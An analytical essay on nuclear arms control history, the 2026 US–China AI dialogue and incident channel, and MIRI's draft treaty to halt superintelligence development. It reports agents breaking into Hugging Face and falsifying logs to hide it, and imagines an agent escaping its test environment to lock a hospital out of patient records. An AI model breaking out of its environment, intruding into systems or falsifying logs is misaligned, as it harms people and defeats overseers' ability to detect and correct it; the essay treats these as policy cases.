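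As an invented example, let λ be 0.1. If A detects one failed attempt in five, B loses its reward with probability 0.28. If inspectors raise the detection rate to four in five, that probability rises to 0.82. But what inspectors learn also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race. If A would do better by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal, B has no reason to let inspectors in.

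The historical cases fit the argument quite well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in dockyards where spies could count them, but failed to limit armies and aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how poorly supplied the British forces were. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even when he no longer had weapons to hide, because the sites they most wanted to see included his palaces and his bodyguards' offices, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I, a similar agreement, succeeded after satellites had improved.

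The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) needed inspectors because the missiles it abolished were mobile and could evade detection by satellite. The Americans first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections but then decided they could not accept them at home, and the final treaty allowed narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

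The INF case is also where the theory looks weakest. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the failed round of talks and the successful one. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy protected incompetence more than it protected the country. Inspections had become less risky because the new procedures were less intrusive, but the leaders had also lowered their estimate of the risk. If the trade-off depends so much on who is judging it, one can too easily use it to explain any failed negotiation. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

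AI data centres are about as hard to hide as battleships, but a satellite cannot see what their chips are computing.

### A treaty with two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II forbids all other members from making or receiving them, and Article III requires those members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them access to the technology. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

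Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no other country can qualify. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The other members cannot change the date by themselves, because an amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

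A cut-off date suited nuclear weapons because a test is a single event that others can usually detect, and AI has no equivalent. A treaty that based membership on which countries had built a certain kind of model as of 2026 would soon be excluding countries even though many of their companies could build one.

Most of the world has accepted the bargain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) counted 187 countries at that year's review conference, five years after the members had extended the treaty indefinitely. In all, 191 states have joined, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Kennedy said in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Nine have them today: the five recognised powers, India, Israel, Pakistan and North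 Korea. More than thirty states have explored acquiring them.

Kennedy was warning rather than making a careful forecast, so the gap between his figure and today's nine nuclear states doesn't prove that the treaty worked. The slowing pace of proliferation is better evidence. Five countries acquired the bomb in the nineteen years to 1964, and five more have done so in the six decades since. One of those later five, South Africa, dismantled its six bombs before it joined the treaty. Other causes also slowed proliferation, especially American protection of allies that might otherwise have wanted their own weapons.

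The nuclear powers did much worse on Article VI. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. It now has about 12,000, but most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and none of the five has given up its arsenal.

### Did the superpowers collude?

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty held because it combined a grand bargain that most states freely accepted with a cartel of the strong. Earlier writers had treated it as one or the other. In their account, some states would want nuclear weapons whatever others did, so the superpowers had to coerce them. The superpowers had to do this together, both to share the burden and because each feared that the other would exploit its restraint. They could manage it only if most states complied willingly.

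*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017) contains four scholars' assessments of this and related work. One of them, the historian Hal Brands, points out that states are more likely to show restraint voluntarily when they expect enforcement, because a state has less reason to want the bomb if it believes the great powers will stop its rivals from getting one.

According to Coe and Vaynman, both superpowers came to see the value of collusion after concluding from experience that nuclear weapons made their allies harder to control. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China fell out with the Soviet Union and tested a bomb in 1964.

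There is good evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on non-proliferation. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva, and both used bribes and threats to get client states to sign. Ten years later, Soviet satellites spotted South Africa preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa into abandoning the test.

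The superpowers were less reliable partners when enforcing non-proliferation interfered with their rivalry. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev, who showed no interest, about action against China's nuclear programme. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and the Americans did not encourage it. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes but tolerated Israel's undeclared arsenal. It also needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brands quotes Harold Brown, then defence secretary, as saying of American objections to the Pakistani programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

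Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, doubts that troublesome allies were the main motive. He thinks the superpowers colluded because they had reached strategic parity. Once Soviet missiles could hit the United States, Washington had to put avoiding war ahead of sharing nuclear weapons with its allies. Moscow's main worry had always been a nuclear-armed West Germany. If Nuti is right, two rivals will cooperate to exclude others only after each accepts that it can't safely win. Neither the United States nor China has clearly accepted that about AI.

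The collusion thesis also understates what the other states achieved. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the treaty's origins, calls Soviet-American cooperation necessary but not sufficient. Non-nuclear states had some leverage over the text because the treaty needed wide support to be legitimate and because Latin American countries were negotiating a nuclear-free zone at the same time. The joint draft of August 1967 had no disarmament article, and Article VI was added after non-nuclear states pressed for one.

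Coe and Vaynman built their theory around two superpowers. Julia Macdonald, a third reviewer, asked whether the regime would survive if the United States no longer wanted to enforce it, and whether China would help as the Soviet Union had. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) points out that the end of the Cold War did not undermine the regime, though many had expected it to. The position in 2026 is worse. A January brief from the Quincy Institute describes Russia and China as spoilers of sanctions they once supported. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026) examines a growing debate over nuclear weapons for American allies. If Washington began to allow its allies to acquire them, it would give up the part of the bargain it had the most power to enforce.

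### The charge of condominium

Outsiders objected from the start. China denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud designed to protect the nuclear powers' monopoly. France refused to sign the test ban or, later, the NPT, though it promised to behave as if it had joined the NPT. India had helped write a 1965 United Nations resolution that called for balanced obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and it rejected the NPT because it found no such balance in it. In 1998, after India had tested again, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid".

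Some American allies said much the same. In 1967 Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, complained of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow. Such complaints grew louder after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. The two countries promised to consult urgently whenever relations between them, or between either of them and another country, seemed to risk nuclear war. Brezhnev had wanted a promise that they would not use nuclear weapons against each other. That would have alarmed NATO, which relied on the threat of using them first against a Soviet invasion. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, weakened the text with secret help from a British diplomat, but most allies had little say in it, and the French suspected a condominium, or joint rule by the two superpowers.

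The test came four months later, in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together to enforce a ceasefire, and warned that he might otherwise act alone. This was close to an offer of joint rule. The Americans refused and put their forces on worldwide alert. In November the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that Europe had been treated as a "non-person". He was right that the Americans hadn't consulted their allies, but the superpowers had just shown that they couldn't run the Middle East together. Deng Xiaoping, speaking for China at the United Nations in 1974, said that collusion between the superpowers was temporary and their competition permanent, which fairly described the previous autumn.

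The charge fits the control of nuclear technology better. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven exporters (Canada, France, Japan, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany) began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. Their guidelines appeared in 1978. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club that now has 48 members. They decide by consensus what they will export and whom they will admit, and their customers have no vote.

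Many developing countries saw the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls as a way around Article IV of the NPT, because suppliers could refuse technology to a state that had kept its promises. The suppliers could answer that India had shown how easily a peaceful programme could produce a bomb. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from its ban on sales to states without full safeguards. China has since blocked India's admission to the group. China and France had joined the NPT in 1992, gaining the privileges of nuclear-weapon states that they had once condemned.

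### From New START to Shenzhen

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It was the last treaty left from a larger system. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe among those that governments had already abandoned. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The breakdown of the wider relationship explains this better than a fear of revealing too much, since both countries had accepted the inspections for nearly a decade.

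Russia offered to extend the New START treaty for a year. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026), Petrovics urged Trump to accept, with some means of verification, and to open talks with Russia and China on equal caps on particular weapons. The treaty expired in February. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernised" deal that included China.

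China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Beijing has long insisted the other two make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. An equal overall cap would require the United States and Russia either to give up most of their weapons or to let China build thousands more. The Soviet Union faced a version of this problem in 1946 and solved it by catching up with the United States.

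Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In a joint declaration they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation but gave no date, and they did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals. Kang reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, which would be roughly the 1963 hotline extended to a third party.

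The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that the declaration also did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the words on nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the meeting "a historic embarrassment".

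European leaders, who were meeting in Berlin that day to support Ukraine, objected more to their absence from the summit than to the text. "A Yalta format will not bring peace," said the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, referring to the 1945 conference at which Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the future of Europe. Putin replied that Yalta had only "codified the existing reality". Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that the summit had not given Putin the Yalta of his dreams.

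The three leaders did not create a condominium as defined here, because they made no decisions that bound anyone. Even "concert" would be generous before they have settled a dispute. In one passage that directly concerned outsiders, the leaders pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, more than three years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London thought this the most interesting part: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman found the summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling".

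Trump and Xi discussed AI with each other, not in a three-way discussion. According to the Korea Times, Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed guardrails were good.

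## The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue

The AI talks between Trump and Xi grew out of an agreement between Xi and Joe Biden. Meeting south of San Francisco in November 2023, Xi and Biden agreed that their governments would discuss AI, as Xinhua reported in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Three years later, the talks have a new name and new people in charge, and have produced the promise of an emergency channel and a spoken understanding about military AI.

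### From Geneva to Washington

US and Chinese officials met once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and the foreign ministry led for China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Both sides called the talks "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Chinese officials hoped the talks would steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

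In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. For some time this was the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI and neither had to disclose anything to the other.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of US president, which Asia Society attributes mainly to who had staffed it. When Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, he announced the meeting on social media as one of "the G2", an old term for joint leadership of the world by the United States and China. The meeting did not restart the AI talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI.

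Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended that gap. The two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American media had reported three topics for the summit, according to The Wire China: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government confirmed the list. Trust was limited. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, as Axios noted in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

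### One agreement in two wordings

The first session of the new Dialogue took place before the leaders announced it. Trade delegations from the two countries met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and by the 21st Xinhua had reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that they had also discussed AI. China's commerce ministry later said, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, had set up the AI dialogue within them and held a first session on risks and benefits. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the inaugural ones, but the White House called them the "next exchange", which fits the ministry's account of an earlier session.

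Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI one after the other, and they are nearly identical. Both commit the governments to a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another session in November, and to a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Neither text includes a limit on development, an inspection, or a standard for how serious an incident must be before one government has to warn the other.

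The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly over the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, but the Chinese text kept "AI". When asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects" the American wording. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* rightly treats this reply as neither a yes nor a no. The name matters little, but the episode shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what both have accepted.

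The Dialogue runs through the trade talks, where Scott Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have other things to bargain with, so one of them could make a concession on AI in return for one on tariffs. But a new tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Neither man runs an agency whose main work is testing AI models, so they will need to borrow people who do that work.

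In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest official account of the Dialogue. He said it aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier suggested that they might discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors. These statements describe only the US side's hopes for the agenda. Bessent also said that Americans should "harbour no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

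The two governments set the next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government is known to have announced a result, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

### A promise about military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, before joining Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". If this holds, it goes well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

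There are reasons to be cautious about the agreement. No written statement from the meeting includes it, as VOA points out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against safety risks and always keep AI under human control. He may have meant weapons, but the text does not mention them.

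Bessent also gave two versions of the promise in the same interview. The first is that a human takes part in any military decision that AI makes, and the second is that no "major military operation" starts without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, but the second might allow a general to approve an operation and leave the rest to machines. The US government has not said whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

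Monitoring would be hard in any case, because outside observers can count missile silos by satellite but cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or had four seconds to press a button. Both militaries also have a reason to want speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the American defence chief, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

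Trump's tone had changed a little. In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". After Shenzhen he said of himself and Xi, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference back in Washington, he spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, and also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

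### An escaped agent in a hospital

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of a hospital that has to close because an AI system accidentally attacked it.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a model that can act through a computer without step-by-step instructions. The agent gets out of its test environment and into a Chengdu hospital's network, where it starts locking staff out of patient records.

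The hospital would probably notice first. Its technicians would see unavailable files and strange logins, perhaps from rented servers in a third country, but would have no sign that the intruder was acting without orders. Chinese investigators might well suspect the American government. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that others could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, gives the same warning about AI-enabled cyber incidents between powers that already distrust each other.

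The developer might know less about an attack than the hospital does, and the hospital could not wait a week for the developer to find out more. From 11 to 13 July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, a week after the attack ended and after Hugging Face had made it public.

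Once the company knew about an incident, it would need to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, the company's lawyers might prefer to finish an internal investigation before anyone told Washington, let alone Beijing.

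Officials in Washington would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, and the two governments have announced no threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country, in which case the call would come as soon as the agent entered the network. If the threshold were serious harm, as Chan suggests, the call might come only when the hospital had to turn patients away. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it could produce so many reports, many of them embarrassing to a particular company, that officials would start withholding some.

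The public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo expects technical staff to run it, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would take an incident quickly to the two leaders if it affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident affecting a single hospital might not qualify, although one affecting twenty probably would.

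The last difficulty is that Beijing might not believe the call. When Johnson used the hotline in 1967 to explain where American aircraft were going, Soviet forces could check by watching them. If an American official said that a cyberattack was an accident, a deliberate attacker would say the same. To convince Beijing, and to help the hospital remove the agent, the official would need to share details such as which accounts the agent had taken and how it moved between machines. Some of those details would reveal how the company builds and tests its systems. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

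The example would be harder still with an open Chinese model, because anyone can download one. A criminal in a third country could send it into an American hospital's computer systems without its developer or the Chinese government knowing. Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about its own models. That works for models that run on their developers' servers, but it works badly for models that anyone can download, which include most of China's best.

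### Chips and the question of slowing down

US export controls already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a data centre in another country. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced an interim rule that restricts this remote access and tightens scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. The next day, Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the summit did not mention the chip rule.

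The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks while his department drafts the measures that cut China's access to computing power. He sees no contradiction between these roles, and in the interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

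The two are harder to separate in practice, because an honest incident report shows what a company was running and where. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from rented American chips in a third country, reporting it could mean admitting to access that the new rule restricts. The company would have a strong reason to keep quiet, even if officials in Beijing wanted to be open. The US could reduce the problem by promising not to use incident reports to enforce its export controls, but it has not announced such a promise, and Congress might dislike one.

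Trump has refused to share technology, telling reporters in September, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. That does not rule out a channel for reporting AI incidents, just as the superpowers could warn each other about nuclear accidents without exchanging bomb designs.

China's position on a slowdown is less clear than Trump suggests. Before the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and added, "That is China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke about developing AI "for good" and keeping it under human control, which does not commit China to either slowing down or continuing at full speed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States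 sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. Beijing may therefore want American companies to be more careful without wanting to restrain its own, just as many in Washington want more caution from Chinese companies but no restraints on American ones.

### What rivals can safely discuss

Researchers had begun looking for common ground before the Dialogue existed. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concerns about algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems. This overlap is useful for setting a first agenda, but it is weaker evidence that the two countries would agree on anything binding, because a Chinese regulator and an American company can both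 write that AI should be reliable and mean different things by it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which technical work would be safe to share. It considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, and finds research on verification and shared protocols comparatively suitable. Verification research is also attractive because any later limit on AI would depend on it.

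For the same reasons, the two governments would need to be careful with Bessent's proposal to compare pre-release tests. A laboratory doesn't give much away by explaining how it organises a test, who may stop a release and how long testers get. The questions in a biological weapons test are riskier to share, because a good set is partly a guide to what a weapon-maker needs to know. Results are sensitive too, since they show a rival where a model is strong. The two sides could therefore share procedures fairly freely and keep most questions and results to themselves.

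Chinese experts have proposed similarly narrow work. The scholar quoted in aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers technical exchanges on safety evaluation, agreement on terminology, and scenario exercises that the two countries could run jointly or in parallel. In a parallel exercise, each government works through the same imagined crisis at home and they compare findings afterwards, so neither needs access to the other's laboratories. The hospital case would be a good first scenario. In China Daily, an expert named Teng lists model testing and crisis communication alongside cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bessent also emphasised testing and crisis communication on 10 November, so progress is most likely there.

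### A hotline on paper

The Dialogue is not a condominium, because the United States and China have made no joint decision about AI that binds a third country, or even one that clearly binds themselves. The United States adopted the chip rule, the measure that reaches furthest into other countries, alone and against China. "Concert" fits slightly better, because the two leaders met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in December. But members of a concert settle their disputes by agreement, and the dispute over chips got worse in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

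The dialogue most closely resembles a hotline, although the 1963 US–Soviet hotline agreement at least specified the equipment. The US and China have agreed in principle to warn each other but have published almost nothing about how they would do it. Such a channel would still be worth having. Officials could fill most of the gaps in the hospital example without giving up any advantage in AI, starting with a domestic duty to report and a named office on each side.

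The talks could become more consequential if they took up pre-release testing. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. If Washington and Beijing agreed on the same requirements, nearly every frontier model in the world would have to meet them, and no other government would have had a say in them. That would be difficult to square with Chinese officials' stated wish for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Such an agreement may be a distant prospect anyway. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship will allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

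## A draft treaty run by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for joint American-Chinese control of AI would stop both countries, and everyone else, from building more capable general-purpose models. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues published a version in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

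They believe that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that companies may build one anyway. They write that many experts see about a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and they argue that governments accept far less risk from any other technology. The halt would last until researchers solved the safety problem, which could take decades.

The MIRI team accepts that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and sketches smaller steps towards it. Early ones include a joint promise not to start AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a secure channel between officials, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi promised in September 2026 would be among the earliest of these steps.

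### The limits in numbers

The main rules limit the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated as FLOP, used to train a model. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires permission and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Companies could keep using models they had already built, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Some developers were already exceeding the upper limit in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

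A second rule requires any group of linked or neighbouring chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit applies to each cluster, so a country could have many clusters below it as long as nobody combined them.

The two rules fit together. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps half of that capacity, so 16 chips manage

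16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second

At that rate, reaching 10^22 takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or about four years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore cross the lower line fairly easily but would have to run the cluster for years to cross the upper one. Scher and colleagues give half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

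### What a university or a small state could do

A well-funded university laboratory has about sixteen H100s, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Under the treaty, it could keep them and run most of its experiments without telling anyone. If it bought a seventeenth, it would have to admit inspectors or move the cluster to a declared site, though it would still own the chips and could use them remotely. It would need permission to train one model for much longer than two weeks.

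Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take 16 chips about five months. It would have to submit its training code and an estimate of the computation, and give the treaty's staff supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it started. Either could refuse or demand changes, while Brazil would have no such power over a run in Texas. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' decisions and does not require them to give reasons. The treaty's technical staff could exempt uses they consider safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

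The restrictions on research could hurt universities more than the chip limit does. They cover methods that make general-purpose training much more efficient, even if a researcher tests them on a single chip. If the authorities classify such work as prohibited, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications remains unrestricted.

A small state would keep access to existing models but could not build a better general one. The same would be true of the United States and China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into two tiers. But American and Chinese companies would keep the strongest existing models and most of the chips, and a country that had neither when the halt began would have little chance to catch up.

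### Two governments and a Director-General

The agreement's governing body is an Executive Council. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections, keeps the registers of chips and proposes changes to the technical limits. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General. Either Council member can veto any of the technical body's decisions.

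Other member states have duties but no vote on the Council. They can raise complaints, request inspections, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and each sends a representative to the division that classifies research. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions. But the Council can amend the whole agreement by itself, and an amendment binds every member as soon as the United States and China agree on it. These two governments also pay the regular budget, which spares poorer countries the cost but leaves them no financial leverage.

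Earlier versions spread power more widely. Scher (2025) described an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, in an August talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used the same training limits as the later draft but gave every member state a vote in a general conference. The conference would elect ten members of a fifteen-seat Council, which would need only a majority for most decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats.

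Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller Council. First, the United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and a structure that ignored their lead would not survive negotiation. Second, the rules can keep up with the technology more easily if fewer governments have to approve each change. They expect that other powerful states, or states with particular leverage over the AI industry, may get seats later, but MIRI's summary describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two countries.

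Suppose the technical body learns that a laboratory can now train models with a tenth of the usual computation, so that a legal run just under 10^24 FLOP could produce what used to take 10^25. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately cut the limit to 10^23 for every member. The new limit lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve it. It is less clear whether one of them could cancel it on the first day. Each has a general veto over the technical body, but MIRI writes in a post about the draft that such changes last thirty days unless "the Council objects", which could mean one member or both.

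### When the two disagree

The effect of a deadlock depends on what the two governments disagree about. If either objects to a training run, it does not happen. If one wants to loosen a limit and the other refuses, the limit stays. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because short-term pressure on one government cannot weaken the rules. But if the governments disagree about an emergency cut to a limit, the old, looser limit returns after thirty days, no matter how serious the danger is.

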